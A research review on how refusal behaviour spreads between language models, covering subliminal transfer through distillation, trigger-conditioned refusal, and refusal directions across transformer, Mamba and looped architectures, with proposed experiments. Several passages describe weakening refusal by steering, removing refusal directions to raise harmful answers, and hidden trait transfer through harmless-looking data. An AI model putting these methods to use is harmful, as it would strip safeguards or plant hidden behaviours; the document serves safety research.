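In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) weakened refusal in Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct by steering each against its own refusal direction at five strengths. At each strength, the steered teacher answered harmless prompts drawn from a set of 1,000, and a fresh copy of the same model, the student, was trained on those answers. A control student was trained on the unsteered teacher's answers to the same prompts. GPT-4.1 then judged each model's answers to 100 harmful requests.

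The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers. It leaves out the weakest steering, which barely changed the teachers.

| Steering | Llama teacher | Llama student | Qwen teacher | Qwen student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Second weakest | 14 | 1 | 23 | 12 |
| Middle | 45 | 5 | 59 | 25 |
| Second strongest | 94 | 25 | 83 | 41 |
| Strongest | 97 | 33 | 92 | 60 |

The transfer ratio is the student's increase over its control divided by the teacher's increase over its unsteered state. At the strongest setting, it is $(33-2)/(97-1) = 0.32$ for Llama and $(60-6)/(92-4) = 0.61$ for Qwen. The Llama figure is less reliable because 19% of that teacher's answers were degenerate, compared with 1% at the next weaker setting.

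A teacher's loss of refusal can therefore pass to a student through answers to harmless prompts. Fine-tuning on such prompts isn't the main cause, since the control student still refused nearly everything. But the study didn't test teachers steered along random directions, so a general disturbance of the teacher might weaken the student's refusals too. König and colleagues suggest that Llama's sharper threshold reflects stronger alignment. They compare the two families at equal steering coefficients, but these don't steer the models equally strongly because the refusal directions have different lengths. Comparing teachers that refuse about equally often is fairer, and it still favors their conclusion. The Llama student gave 5% unsafe answers when its teacher gave 45%, while a Qwen student gave 12% when its teacher gave 23%.

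The study measured only behavior in the students. It used the refusal direction to change the teachers but didn't check whether the students' activations had shifted along it, as the steering-vector account predicts they would. Every teacher and student started from the same weights, so the results don't apply to models from different families.

### Teachers trained to accept or avoid harm

*Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) used teachers and students from different pretraining runs. The researchers trained versions of Qwen3 32B and Mistral Small 24B on 22 short scenarios that each end in a decision. One version learned to accept a risk of harm to people for the sake of its task, and another learned to avoid it. The researchers also included an unmodified version and a control trained on neutral scenarios. The teachers then answered 16,364 science and technology questions, and the researchers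 kept only questions that every version could answer correctly. The students were Qwen 2.5, Ministral and Granite models with 7–8 billion parameters, and their training data contained no harmful requests or refusals.

In the main test, ManagerBench, the model runs an operation and must choose between its goal and avoiding a stated risk to people. The harm-accepting Qwen3 teacher avoided harm in 24.9% of scenarios and the harm-avoiding one in 56.3%. Their Qwen 2.5 students did so in 31.0% and 58.7%, and their Granite students in 28.1% and 51.5%. Most of the gap between the teachers therefore reappeared in students from other pretraining runs. The effect was weaker with Mistral teachers, whose Granite students barely differed from each other.

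Refusal rates on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench showed no consistent difference between students. The three Qwen3 teachers also behaved similarly, complying with 4.5–5.5% of HarmBench requests and 29–31% of SORRY-Bench requests, so the result doesn't rule out that refusal can pass from teacher to student this way.

Two further tests showed that part of the trait lies in small word choices. At about 2% of positions in an answer, the other teacher would have predicted a different next word. Leaving these positions out of the loss reduced the gap between Granite students from 23.5 to 9.5 percentage points, and between Qwen students from 27.7 to 19.6. Leaving out the same number of random positions didn't reduce the Granite gap and barely changed the Qwen gap.

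In the other test, a third model rewrote every answer before training. Students of the two teachers still differed in all nine combinations of rewriter and student. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that paraphrasing destroys the hidden signal and that transfer requires shared starting weights. Tang and Yen find that neither claim holds in their experiments, probably because explanations in ordinary language contain cues that any model can learn from, whereas number sequences contain very few.

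The rewriter also had a strong effect. After training on answers from the unmodified teacher, a Qwen student avoided harm 18.6 points more often than before if Granite had rewritten the answers, but 14.5 points less often if Ministral had. Paraphrasing a dataset may therefore replace the teacher's influence with the rewriter's.

The effect appeared even when the students wrote all the training text and the teachers only supplied probabilities. Students scored by the harm-accepting teacher avoided harm in 28.4% (Qwen) and 33.4% (Granite) of scenarios, compared with 35.8% and 42.5% for those scored by the harm-avoiding teacher. The study measured behavior and didn't compare activations.

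### A refusal trigger passed on through text or probabilities

In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) compared students trained on a teacher's sampled text with students trained on its output probabilities. They trained a Qwen teacher and a Gemma teacher to refuse when a prompt contained a trigger and to behave normally otherwise. For each of four triggers, they distilled each teacher into a student of the same size and a smaller one. The training material was either 3,000 ordinary questions or 3,000 number sequences.

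The teachers refused 98.5–100% of triggered prompts. Students trained on sampled text refused 1.72% of these prompts on average, slightly less than the 2.19% for models trained without distillation. Students trained on probabilities refused 20.47% on average and up to 85.5%, although their training data included no examples of the trigger causing a refusal.

The two training signals differ less in kind than these numbers suggest. If the teacher gives token $v$ the probability $p(v)$ and the student gives it $q(v)$, the losses are

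$$\ell_{\text{text}} = -\log q(y), \qquad \ell_{\text{prob}} = -\sum_v p(v)\log q(v)$$

where $y$ is the token that the teacher sampled. The second loss is the average of the first over all tokens the teacher might have sampled, so on the same text both push the student in the same direction on average. But sampling hides rare events. Suppose the teacher starts a refusal with probability 0.01% on every ordinary prompt. In 3,000 sampled answers, one would expect 0.3 refusals, so the student will most likely see none. The probabilities contain this information on all 3,000 prompts.

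With more data, sampled text should therefore also pass a triggered behavior to a student, and Dubiński and colleagues found that it can. Their teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, and their students learned only from its number sequences. Students trained on the teacher's probabilities for 90,000 sequences answered in French on 23.5% of such prompts and never when the prompt contained a man's name. Students trained on sampled numbers reached at most 17.0%, which took 4.5 million sequences.

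The highest refusal rate also depended on the trigger, which combined common words from the training questions, so the student could learn how the teacher reacted to the individual words. The other three triggers gave rates of 41.5–46.0% for the same student. Smaller students inherited less of the teacher's refusal behavior. With the common-word trigger and ordinary questions, refusals fell from 69.0% in the larger Qwen student to 19.0% in the smaller one, and from 85.5% to 56.5% in the Gemma students. The smaller students differ from the teacher in both size and pretraining run, so the drop can't be attributed to either one alone.

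The students learned when to refuse, but none reproduced the teacher's refusal sentence word for word. This is some evidence that distillation can pass on part of a refusal profile without also passing on a stock phrase. Mansurov and colleagues measured answers and token probabilities but not refusal directions, and they ran most conditions with one seed.

### Distillation from a safety-pretrained teacher

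A student from a different model family than its teacher can also learn to keep refusing after later fine-tuning. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used SafeLM 1.7B as the teacher. Its pretraining text included rewritten unsafe passages and refusal dialogues. In their main method, on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and learns from the teacher's probabilities at each token. The students also trained on ordinary instruction and safety data. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on school mathematics problems, which tends to weaken refusal, and measured how often it gave harmful answers on four test sets.

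| Training of the SmolLM2 1.7B student | Harmful answers before mathematics | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety data only | 2.6% | 14.2% |
| Post-trained teacher, student writes the text | 1.8% | 15.8% |
| Safety-pretrained teacher, teacher writes the text | 0.3% | 15.5% |
| Safety-pretrained teacher, student writes the text | 0.2% | 5.2% |

Only the last combination protected the student. The last two rows aren't perfectly comparable, because the method also changed the direction of the divergence in the loss. With the same teacher, the share of harmful answers rose to 11.6% for Llama 3.2 3B, compared with 18.7% with ordinary safety data only, and to 11.9% for Llama 3 8B, compared with 16.7%. These models have different tokenizers and pretraining runs from the teacher, so the teacher's probabilities can help students from other model families.

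The prompts came from the teacher's safety-related pretraining text, so this is not subliminal learning. The experiment also provides little evidence about refusal profiles, because all the models refused almost everything before the mathematics training and only overall rates are reported. Shang and colleagues measured the probabilities of harmful words as well as the models' answers. They found that on-policy distillation lowered these probabilities almost as far as in the teacher's own post-trained version, but they didn't measure refusal geometry.

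### A test with two teachers

None of these four experiments compares the student's refusal direction with the teacher's. Budathoki and colleagues measured refusal directions after distillation under different templates, but compared each student with its own earlier state. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) found that distillation made the representations of teacher and student more similar, mostly early in training, but it measured similarity across the whole representation space, not between refusal directions.

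A better test needs two teachers that refuse different things. Researchers could post-train one base model twice to make teachers A and B. Both would refuse the same clearly harmful requests and have the same overall refusal rate. Each would also refuse questions about a few harmless topics that the other answers, because unusual mistakes like these best show which teacher a student learned from.

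Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, collected about 10,030 prompts on topics sensitive in China that the released model DeepSeek-R1 avoids answering properly but that three other models didn't flag as unsafe. These prompts would make a good test of whether a student model learned from R1. However, only 2.7% of R1's responses to them were explicit refusals. The rest were stock statements of the Chinese government's position, which an ordinary refusal judge would miss.

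The students would start from three base models: the teachers' own pretraining run, a second run on the same corpus, and a run on another corpus. DataDecide already has suitable runs. Each student would train on one of three versions of its teacher's answers:

- The original answers, including refusals.
- The same answers, with one outside model paraphrasing both teachers' text.
- Only answers to questions that both teachers answered, with every refusal removed.

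Two teachers, three base models and three versions make 18 conditions, and three seeds per condition make 54 students. Repeating the test with output probabilities would double the number of students.

Using a keyword filter to remove refusals from the teachers' data would also delete many answers that aren't refusals. In *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026), a search for typical refusal openings in four distillation datasets returned 324 answers, of which only 57 were real refusals. Researchers also have to drop the same questions from both teachers' data, or the missing topics would reveal what each teacher refused. A student that has never seen a refusal may refuse too rarely for its refusal profile to be measured, so all students should also get the same small set of human-written refusals, on topics where the teachers agree.

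Let $r$ be the corrected correlation between two refusal profiles on prompts that no student trained on, and let $S_A$ and $S_B$ be students of the two teachers with the same base model. The teacher's mark is

$$M = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\,r(S_A,A) - r(S_A,B) + r(S_B,B) - r(S_B,A)\,\right]$$

If $S_A$ correlates at 0.80 with A and 0.65 with B, and $S_B$ at 0.78 with B and 0.66 with A, then $M$ is 0.135. Chang and colleagues could identify a model's pretraining run from its refusal profile, so students that share the teachers' pretraining run may resemble both teachers for that reason alone. This resemblance doesn't affect $M$, because it raises each student's correlations with both teachers by about the same amount. The paraphraser's influence should mostly cancel out of $M$ too.

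If $M$ is close to zero even with the original answers, but all the students still refuse in similar ways, they have reached a common solution that doesn't depend on the teacher. If $M$ is clearly positive with the original answers but close to zero when refusals are removed, students copy the refusals in their training data, and distillation works much like shared safety data. If the mark remains after refusals are removed, but only in students from the teachers' own run, that would be subliminal learning of the usual kind, which can't explain similarities between families. If it also remains in students from other runs, distillation could make families alike even when developers filter out every refusal.

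Researchers can also compare the refusal directions of students trained from the same base model, using raw cosines to check whether two students of one teacher have more similar directions than students of different teachers. This works only if the teachers' own directions differ by more than a change of post-training seed would produce. If students of one teacher refused more similar requests but did not have more similar directions, that would mean that distillation affects which requests a model refuses, while something else determines the mechanism.

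## Experiments that change the architecture

A teacher model could determine which requests a student refuses while inductive bias determines how it refuses them. Inductive bias here can mean that one architecture finds the same few-direction solution from different data, which researchers test by varying only the data. It can also mean that different architectures find the same solution, which they test by varying only the architecture.

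If a model without attention also refuses through one direction, attention can't explain the similarity, but the data still could. So could a bias that both architectures share because both learn to predict the next token by gradient descent.

### Why training might favor single directions

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical reason to expect such a shared bias. A language model scores token $y$ after context $x$ by the inner product $f(x)\cdot g(y)$, where $f(x)$ is the final activation and $g(y)$ is the token's output vector. The theory treats each token as a combination of yes-or-no concepts. For example, "king" and "queen" differ only in gender. Let $\mathbf{v}_c$ be the difference between the output vectors of two tokens that differ in one concept and have the same values, $c$, for all the others.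 The concept is linear if $\mathbf{v}_c$ points in the same direction for every $c$.

The first argument concerns contexts that leave the concept open, where the model's log-odds between the two tokens are $f(x)\cdot\mathbf{v}_c$. If the model has learned that these odds are always the same, then $f(x)\cdot\mathbf{v}_c = f(x)\cdot\mathbf{v}_{c'}$ for every such context, so the differences must be equal within the space those contexts span. This condition is strict because it holds mainly for independent concepts.

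The second argument concerns contexts that settle the concept, with activations $\mathbf{f}_1$ for "yes" and $\mathbf{f}_0$ for "no". The model has to give tokens with the wrong value almost no probability, which leads to the loss

$$L(\mathbf{v}_c) = e^{-\mathbf{f}_1\cdot\mathbf{v}_c} + e^{\mathbf{f}_0\cdot\mathbf{v}_c}, \qquad -\nabla L = e^{-\mathbf{f}_1\cdot\mathbf{v}_c}\,\mathbf{f}_1 - e^{\mathbf{f}_0\cdot\mathbf{v}_c}\,\mathbf{f}_0$$

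Every gradient step is a combination of $\mathbf{f}_1$ and $-\mathbf{f}_0$, which don't depend on $c$. The loss approaches zero only as $\mathbf{v}_c$ grows without limit, so the starting point matters less and less, and the differences for all $c$ turn towards the same direction.

The proof covers a subproblem with only two contexts and assumes that every combination of concepts has its own token. It also assumes either that the activations stay fixed or that all the vectors start out perpendicular and equally long. In simulations with three to seven concepts, the differences for one concept had average cosines of 0.97 or more, and training with Adam, a more common optimizer, gave a similar pattern. Jiang and colleagues also found alignment in Llama 2, but it was much weaker.

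Refusal is roughly a yes-or-no concept determined by the request, so the theory suggests that any network with this kind of output layer should represent it along a direction. However, the theory covers only the final activations and the output vectors, while researchers usually find refusal directions in middle layers. It also doesn't explain why requests about weapons and fraud should count as one concept, and in the simulations, different concepts had nearly perpendicular directions.

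### Refusal without attention

A state-space model such as Mamba has no attention. It reads one token at a time and keeps a summary of fixed size, $\mathbf{h}_t$, which it updates by

$$\mathbf{h}_t = e^{\delta_t A}\,\mathbf{h}_{t-1} + \delta_t B_t \mathbf{x}_t, \qquad \mathbf{y}_t = C_t\mathbf{h}_t + D\mathbf{x}_t$$

The model computes the step size $\delta_t$, the input weights $B_t$ and the readout weights $C_t$ from the current token. $A$ and $D$ stay fixed after training. Each layer adds its output to the activations, as a transformer layer does.

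Bosco and Srinivasan trained probes on the parts of one layer in Falcon-Mamba 7B to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones with matched wording. The probes had an AUROC of 0.95 on the step size, 0.79 on the input weights, 0.78 on the readout weights and 0.99 on the layer's output. But the step size doesn't seem to control refusal. When they replaced it with a constant, probes could detect harm just as well from the output, and the refusal rate on 24 prompts changed only slightly, from 91.7% to 95.8%.

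They then took refusal directions from transformers, rotated them into models with other architectures and removed them there. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered harmfully. RWKV-6 is another recurrent model, and Zamba2 mixes Mamba layers with attention.

| Model and place of removal | Source | No removal | Rotated direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
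| Falcon-Mamba | Llama 3.1 | 10.5 | 44.0 | 9.0 |
| Falcon-Mamba | Mistral | 10.5 | 45.0 | 9.5 |
| RWKV-6 | Llama 3.1 | 3.0 | 54.7 | 32.3 |
| Zamba2, Mamba layers | Llama 3.1 | 8.9 | 93.3 | 22.8 |
| Zamba2, attention layers | Llama 3.1 | 8.9 | 16.7 | 8.9 |

The result is clearest for Falcon-Mamba, whose answers also stayed coherent. Removing its own direction gave 41.5%, about the same as removing the rotated ones. In RWKV-6, even removing a random direction disrupted many refusals, which means much of the effect there isn't specific to the refusal direction.

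These tests are better evidence on whether Falcon-Mamba has a refusal direction than on whether it shares one with Llama. After rotation, the Llama direction almost coincided with Falcon-Mamba's own, so removing either was bound to have nearly the same effect. The evidence for a shared direction therefore depends on the rotation. Bosco and Srinivasan fitted it on a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts and checked it with shuffled pairs and held-out categories.

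Where researchers measure the refusal direction also affects the results. In Falcon-Mamba, amplifying a direction taken from the layers' own outputs cut one jailbreak's success rate from 98.0% to about 6%, wherever the researchers added it. At the same strength, a direction taken from the accumulated activations made the text degenerate. Arditi and colleagues used accumulated activations successfully in transformers, so applying the same procedure to every architecture could produce false differences between them.

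A model without attention can also represent harm yet rarely refuse. In Codestral-Mamba, a code model with light safety training, a probe perfectly separated harmful from harmless prompts, but amplifying the direction that separates them never made the model refuse while its text stayed coherent. Base Mamba models with 130 million to 7 billion parameters already contain readable information about harm, as base transformers do.

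### Models that repeat their layers

Looped models change a different part of the architecture by applying the same block of layers several times, so that $\mathbf{h}_{k+1} = F(\mathbf{h}_k, \mathbf{x})$, where $\mathbf{x}$ is the input and $\mathbf{h}_k$ is the activation after $k$ loops. Because the same weights process the activation in every loop, researchers can compare directions from different loops with a raw cosine.

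Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, studied the Ouro models, which normally run four loops. Versions labelled "Thinking" had extra training in reasoning.

| Measurement | Ouro 1.4B | Ouro 1.4B Thinking | Ouro 2.6B Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of a harm probe after one loop | 0.960 | 0.967 | 0.982 |
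| AUROC of a harm probe after four loops | 0.982 | 0.986 | 0.989 |
| Cosine between one-loop and four-loop refusal directions | 0.412 | 0.486 | 0.842 |
| Harmful requests refused after four loops | 95% | 98% | 95% |
| The same with the refusal direction removed | 13% | 75% | 89% |

The harmfulness of a request can be read from the model almost at once, but the refusal direction settles later, especially in the smaller models. Refusal behavior follows a similar pattern. When Ouro 1.4B Thinking ran one loop instead of four, the difference between its refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests fell from 83 to 13 percentage points. Ouro 2.6B Thinking, whose direction settles earliest, still had a difference of 46 points with one loop.

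The low cosine could partly come from how the group defined the direction, as the average activation on prompts the model refused minus the average on prompts it complied with. The model refuses different prompts after one loop, so if the group sorted the prompts again at each depth, the two directions also contrast different sets of prompts.

Adding the four-loop direction after one loop gives causal evidence, but only one of the three models responded selectively. In Ouro 1.4B Thinking, refusals rose from 32% to 91% on harmful requests and from 49% to 69% on harmless ones. In the other two models, they rose by similar amounts on both. In the removal experiments, a single direction accounted for most refusals only in Ouro 1.4B. However, Azizi and colleagues intervened only at a shared normalization layer, so the other layers may have restored the direction in the larger model.

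The training objective can change how early a looped model refuses selectively, even when the architecture and data stay the same, so late refusal isn't a fixed property of looping. The group trained Ouro 1.4B on the same refusal data in two ways, applying the loss either after the last loop or after a randomly chosen one. After one loop, the difference between refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests averaged 7 points with the first method and 43 points with the second, over three seeds each.

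### Holding the data fixed

None of these models isolates the effect of architecture. Falcon-Mamba, RWKV-6 and Zamba2 probably learned from much of the same web text as Llama and Mistral, and perhaps from refusals by the same teacher models. Shared data could explain why their directions match, and differences in post-training could explain why RWKV-6 gave a weaker result. The architectures also share many features, including layers that add to a running activation and an output layer that scores every token. Replacing attention therefore doesn't remove the bias that Jiang and colleagues describe.

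In an early comparison, *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) tested a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model and a 3-billion-parameter transformer that were pretrained on the same corpus and fine-tuned on the same chat data. Steering had little or no effect on refusal in either model. This doesn't rule out a refusal direction in the models, because the test used multiple-choice questions about refusing and the chat data may have taught the models little about refusing.

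General features look similar across architectures when the data is the same. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compared Pythia-160M with Mamba-130M, which share a corpus and a tokenizer. It used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many features that are each active on few tokens, and matched every Pythia feature with its most correlated Mamba feature. The mean correlation was 0.74, compared with 0.76 for a Pythia model trained with another seed and 0.81 for a second autoencoder trained on the same model. Changing the architecture thus lowered the correlation only slightly more than changing the seed did. The best matches were mostly simple features, such as those for a single word, while abstract features matched less well. Harm is presumably one of the more abstract features, and these base models had no refusal training.

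The best existing pair for studying how architecture affects refusal is probably Olmo 3 7B and Olmo Hybrid 7B. The hybrid, described in *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026), replaces three quarters of the attention layers with Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design. The two models' pretraining data is largely the same, and the data for their last two stages of post-training is identical, but an earlier post-training stage added tool-use data for the hybrid. The paper doesn't study safety. Researchers could compare the two models' refusal directions and profiles without any new training, but because each model was pretrained only once, they couldn't tell an effect of architecture from an effect of the random seed.

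Merrill and colleagues also trained small pure transformer, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 models with the same data and optimizer settings. At 1 billion parameters, the transformer and DeltaNet models predicted text about equally well (0.682 and 0.677 bits per byte), so a difference in capability wouldn't distort the comparison. A full experiment would give all three architectures the same post-training, with at least three seeds each. It would also need a second optimizer, tuned to reach the same loss, because the theoretical argument depends on the learning method.

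Testing every combination of three architectures, two optimizers and three seeds would take 18 pretraining runs. If each run used as much compute as one of Chang and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter runs, all 18 would take 72 days on one eight-GPU machine. The effect of architecture would be how much less similar two models are when they differ in both architecture and seed than when they differ only in seed. Models with different architectures can't share starting weights, but this probably matters little, since sharing them made no clear difference in Chang and colleagues' partial reruns.

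### An arbitrary refusal rule

All 18 models would still learn about harm from the same corpus, so they couldn't show whether the few-direction structure needs a concept of harm. Training models to follow an arbitrary refusal rule could test this. For each copy of the model, researchers might randomly choose 20 of 40 harmless topics to refuse. One copy might refuse questions about volcanoes, chess and tax forms but answer questions about bread and rivers. The post-training data would contain no harmful requests, and the refusals wouldn't mention danger or policy.

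Existing work comes close but doesn't provide this test. Labunets's model learned to refuse questions on only one topic, chemistry, and it could already refuse. When Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction from released models, the models refused far fewer harmful requests but still refused roughly 30–50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. Refusals for these other reasons therefore seem to have a partly separate mechanism. But the reasons aren't arbitrary, and the models had also learned to refuse harmful requests.

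The experiment needs two comparison groups with the same number of topics and examples. One would learn to refuse 20 harmful topics, and the other would learn to refuse 20 harmless but related topics, such as outdoor sports. Researchers should vary the first tokens of the refusals in every group to rule out stock opening phrases as a cause. They should also start from a base model trained on text older than chat assistants, such as C4, to rule out refusals learned from pretraining text.

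Cosines between topics can mislead here. Suppose the topics' average activations, measured from their common center, are perpendicular and all have length $a$. Researchers find each refused topic's direction by subtracting the average of $n$ allowed topics, which has squared length $a^2/n$. All the directions then share the subtracted part, and the cosine between any two is

$$\frac{a^2/n}{a^2 + a^2/n} = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

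The cosine is about 0.05 with 20 allowed topics but 0.5 with one, even though the topics share no mechanism. Joad and colleagues used one pool of harmless prompts for most of their categories, so some of the similarity they found may come from that shared pool. Measuring the cosines before and after post-training would show how much similarity the training added.

A causal test is more informative. Researchers would compute a direction from ten of the refused topics, remove it, and count refusals on the other ten. If those refusals also disappear, the topics share a mechanism. All refusals inevitably share some processing near the output, where the model has to produce a refusing answer, so researchers should compare the groups layer by layer and at equal refusal rates. They should also ask the model whether its refused topics could cause harm, as Zhao and colleagues did, in case it has learned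 to treat volcanoes and chess as dangerous.

If training a model to follow the arbitrary rule produces the same structure as training it to refuse harmful topics, a shared concept of harm isn't needed to explain that structure, although such a concept could still influence which requests chat models refuse. If training on harmful topics and on outdoor sports both produce the structure but training on the arbitrary topics doesn't, a model may be able to build refusal on any concept it already has. Teaching the same arbitrary rule to the matched transformer and DeltaNet models would then show whether the structure depends on attention.

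## A combined experiment to separate the explanations

No published experiment varies the pretraining run, the author of the refusals, the chat template and the refusal openings together, so it is unclear how large their effects are relative to one another, or whether one effect would disappear if researchers held another factor fixed. A single experiment with about 150 small models could measure all four effects. Nobody has run it, but researchers have already used nearly all of its parts.

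### The models to train

The experiment would start from six public base models, three seeds for each of two DataDecide pretraining corpora. C4 is a good choice for one corpus because it predates chat assistants. The other could be the educational 3% of DCLM, whose models have the most unusual refusal profiles. If the two corpora were similar, an effect of pretraining would be hard to detect.

Each base model would go through post-training in every combination of three factors:

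- Refusals by people, by teacher model A or by teacher model B, all answering the same prompts.
- One of two chat templates, for all the training data.
- One stock opening for every refusal, or sixteen equally common openings with different first tokens.

This makes 6 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 72 models, or 144 with two post-training seeds. The second seed is worth the extra training because it provides pairs of models that share every factor and differ only in seed, which are needed to show how similar two models can get.

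As in the test with two teachers, the authors should agree on clearly harmful requests and refuse equally often overall, but decide borderline requests for themselves. If researchers fixed every decision, a teacher could pass on its wording but little of its judgement about what to refuse. The assigned openings must replace the authors' own first words in all three sets, so that researchers don't mistake a difference in openings for an effect of authorship.

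Researchers also need to remove refusals from the general chat data, since other models wrote much of it. Preference data has the same problem, so researchers should measure every model before and after preference training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* also supports measuring at both points, since its branches refused about equally often after fine-tuning and diverged only later.

Two smaller arms would vary the harmful requests and the architecture, which the main design holds fixed. In the first, each of the six base models learns from teacher A's refusals of a different set of harmful requests, which adds six models. In the second, researchers pretrain three models on the C4 corpus with Gated DeltaNet layers instead of attention, keeping the same width and tokenizer as the transformers. Each of these three gets four of the twelve kinds of post-training (refusals by people or teacher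 A, with either style of opening, in one template). Researchers can then compare the resulting models with C4 transformers that had the same post-training.

### A baseline plus a term for each shared factor

For models $i$ and $j$, let $s_{ij}$ be their similarity, such as the corrected correlation between their refusal profiles. A simple model is

$$s_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_C C_{ij} + \beta_R R_{ij} + \beta_A A_{ij} + \beta_T T_{ij} + \beta_O O_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

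Each capital letter on the right is 1 if the two models share that factor and 0 otherwise, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the remaining error. Two models from the same run always share a corpus, so both $\beta_C$ and $\beta_R$ apply to them.

| Term | What the two models share | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta_0$ | None of the varied factors | Everything the design holds fixed |
| $\beta_C$ | Corpus | Pretraining text |
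| $\beta_R$ | Pretraining run | Chance features of one run |
| $\beta_A$ | Author of the refusals | Distillation, or learning from the same answers |
| $\beta_T$ | Chat template | Copied formats |
| $\beta_O$ | Style of opening | Stock refusal openings |

The baseline is the hardest term to interpret. Two models that share none of the varied factors still have the same architecture, learning method and general chat data, and they learned to refuse the same requests. They may also share a concept of harm that any large corpus would teach. A high baseline therefore fits inductive bias, a shared concept of harm and shared safety data equally well. The arm with new requests shows how much of the baseline comes from the safety data, and the DeltaNet arm shows how much depends on attention. Only a control such as the arbitrary refusal rule can separate inductive bias from a shared concept of harm.

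The author term is ambiguous too, because two models with the same author also learned from the same text. If sharing the human-written refusals makes two models as similar as sharing teacher A's does, the shared text is enough to explain the effect. If distillation contributes, sharing a teacher should increase similarity more than sharing the human refusals does, especially on the borderline requests.

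The analysis needs separate terms for pairs in which both models have the stock opening and pairs in which both have varied openings. If stock openings concentrate refusal in one direction, two models with the stock opening should be more alike than two with varied openings.

Researchers would fit the whole model twice, once to refusal profiles and once to refusal geometry. For geometry, they should use orthogonal alignment for every pair, even those from the same run. If they compared same-run pairs by raw cosine, the run term would partly reflect alignment error.

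### An example with invented numbers

Suppose the experiment gave these averages for pairs that share only the factors listed. All the numbers are invented.

| What the two models share | Profile correlation | Cosine after alignment |
|---|---|---|
| None of the varied factors | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Corpus | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Corpus and run | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Author | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Template | 0.51 | 0.65 |
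| Opening style | 0.54 | 0.78 |

Subtracting the first row gives the terms. For profiles, the author term is 0.66 − 0.50 = 0.16 and the opening term is 0.04. For geometry, the author term is 0.02 and the opening term is 0.18. In this imaginary result, the author mostly determines which requests a model refuses, and the openings mostly determine the mechanism of refusal.

Both baselines are larger than any of the terms, so most of the similarity would come from factors the main design doesn't vary. Some of the profile baseline would come from the prompts, so researchers should repeat the profile analysis after removing the average effect of each request and each jailbreak wording.

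### When the effects don't add up

Chang and colleagues' results already contradict the simple model's assumption that sharing a run adds the same amount of similarity whatever else two models share. Sharing a run raised the correlation by 0.171 for models with the same safety data but by only 0.088 for models with different safety data. Adding the separate effects of run and safety data predicts a correlation of 0.902 for models that share both, well below the actual 0.985.

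The cap of 1 on correlations doesn't fully explain the discrepancy, which gets larger under the Fisher transformation, a rescaling that stretches the scale near 1. A likely reason is that some of a run's peculiarities are reactions to particular training examples, so two runs share them only when trained on the same examples.

The model therefore needs at least one interaction term, $\beta_{RA}R_{ij}A_{ij}$, for pairs that share both run and author. The interaction between author and opening style matters most for separating the competing explanations. If a shared teacher made models more alike only when refusals had varied openings, a stock phrase might be hiding the teacher's influence in the other refusals. Researchers should choose two or three interactions before training, because many are possible and, with so few base models, some will look large by chance.

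### Statistical power with six base models

The 72 models form 2,556 pairs, but these pairs are far from independent. Each model appears in 71 of them, and the twelve models built on the same base model share its peculiarities. For questions about pretraining, the experiment effectively has only six observations, one for each base model.

Resampling prompts doesn't reveal this problem, because it shows only how the result might change with other prompts. In Chang and colleagues' partial reruns, sharing starting weights changed the correlation by −0.001, and resampling prompts gave an interval of −0.008 to 0.007. Leaving out one base model at a time gave a standard error of 0.051, more than ten times what that interval implies.

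This second method is the jackknife. If $\hat\theta_{(k)}$ is the estimate without base model $k$ and $\bar\theta$ is the average of the $n$ such estimates, then

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{n-1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(\hat\theta_{(k)} - \bar\theta\right)^2}$$

The post-training factors are much easier to measure than the corpus because every base model goes through all twelve kinds of post-training and so gives its own estimate of the author, template and opening terms. If an effect varies between base models with a standard deviation of 0.03, six base models give a standard error of 0.012 and a 95% interval of about ±0.03, which is enough to detect a term of 0.05. The real variation may be smaller. In the safety data swap, the correlation between same-run models with different safety data had a jackknife standard error of only 0.003, though that came from three base models.

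A permutation test of the corpus term would reassign the six base models to two groups of three and check how often a random grouping gives as large a difference as the real one. There are only ten such groupings, so the p-value cannot fall below 0.1, however large the effect. Adding a third corpus with three seeds would raise the number of groupings to 280 and the number of models from 144 to 216. This is probably worthwhile if the effect of the corpus is a main question. Otherwise, the 150 models from 25 corpora already give a better estimate of its average effect.

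### Matching refusal rates

Models that refuse almost everything or almost nothing can't be compared well, because their profiles hardly vary between prompts. The judge labelled 78% of the jailbreak prompts as answered by Chang and colleagues' 150-million-parameter models. The variance in these models' refusal rates between prompts was about a third of that for the 1-billion-parameter models (0.042 compared with 0.122). Correcting for noise doesn't fix this. Chang and colleagues required every model's average refusal rate to lie between 10% and 90%, which is a sensible minimum requirement for the new experiment too.

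Researchers could match refusal rates more closely by choosing a checkpoint from each training run, using prompts outside the main test, but the models would then differ in how long they had trained. They could instead shift every prompt's activation by the same small amount along the model's own refusal direction. In one model, Chang and colleagues found that moving from half a standard deviation below the normal projection to half a standard deviation above it raised the refusal rate by 14 percentage points. The profile barely changed, and its correlation with the original was still about 0.99. Shifts of two standard deviations lowered the correlation to about 0.87, so this method works only for small differences in refusal rate. Researchers should also report the unmatched results, because an effect on how often models refuse is a finding too.

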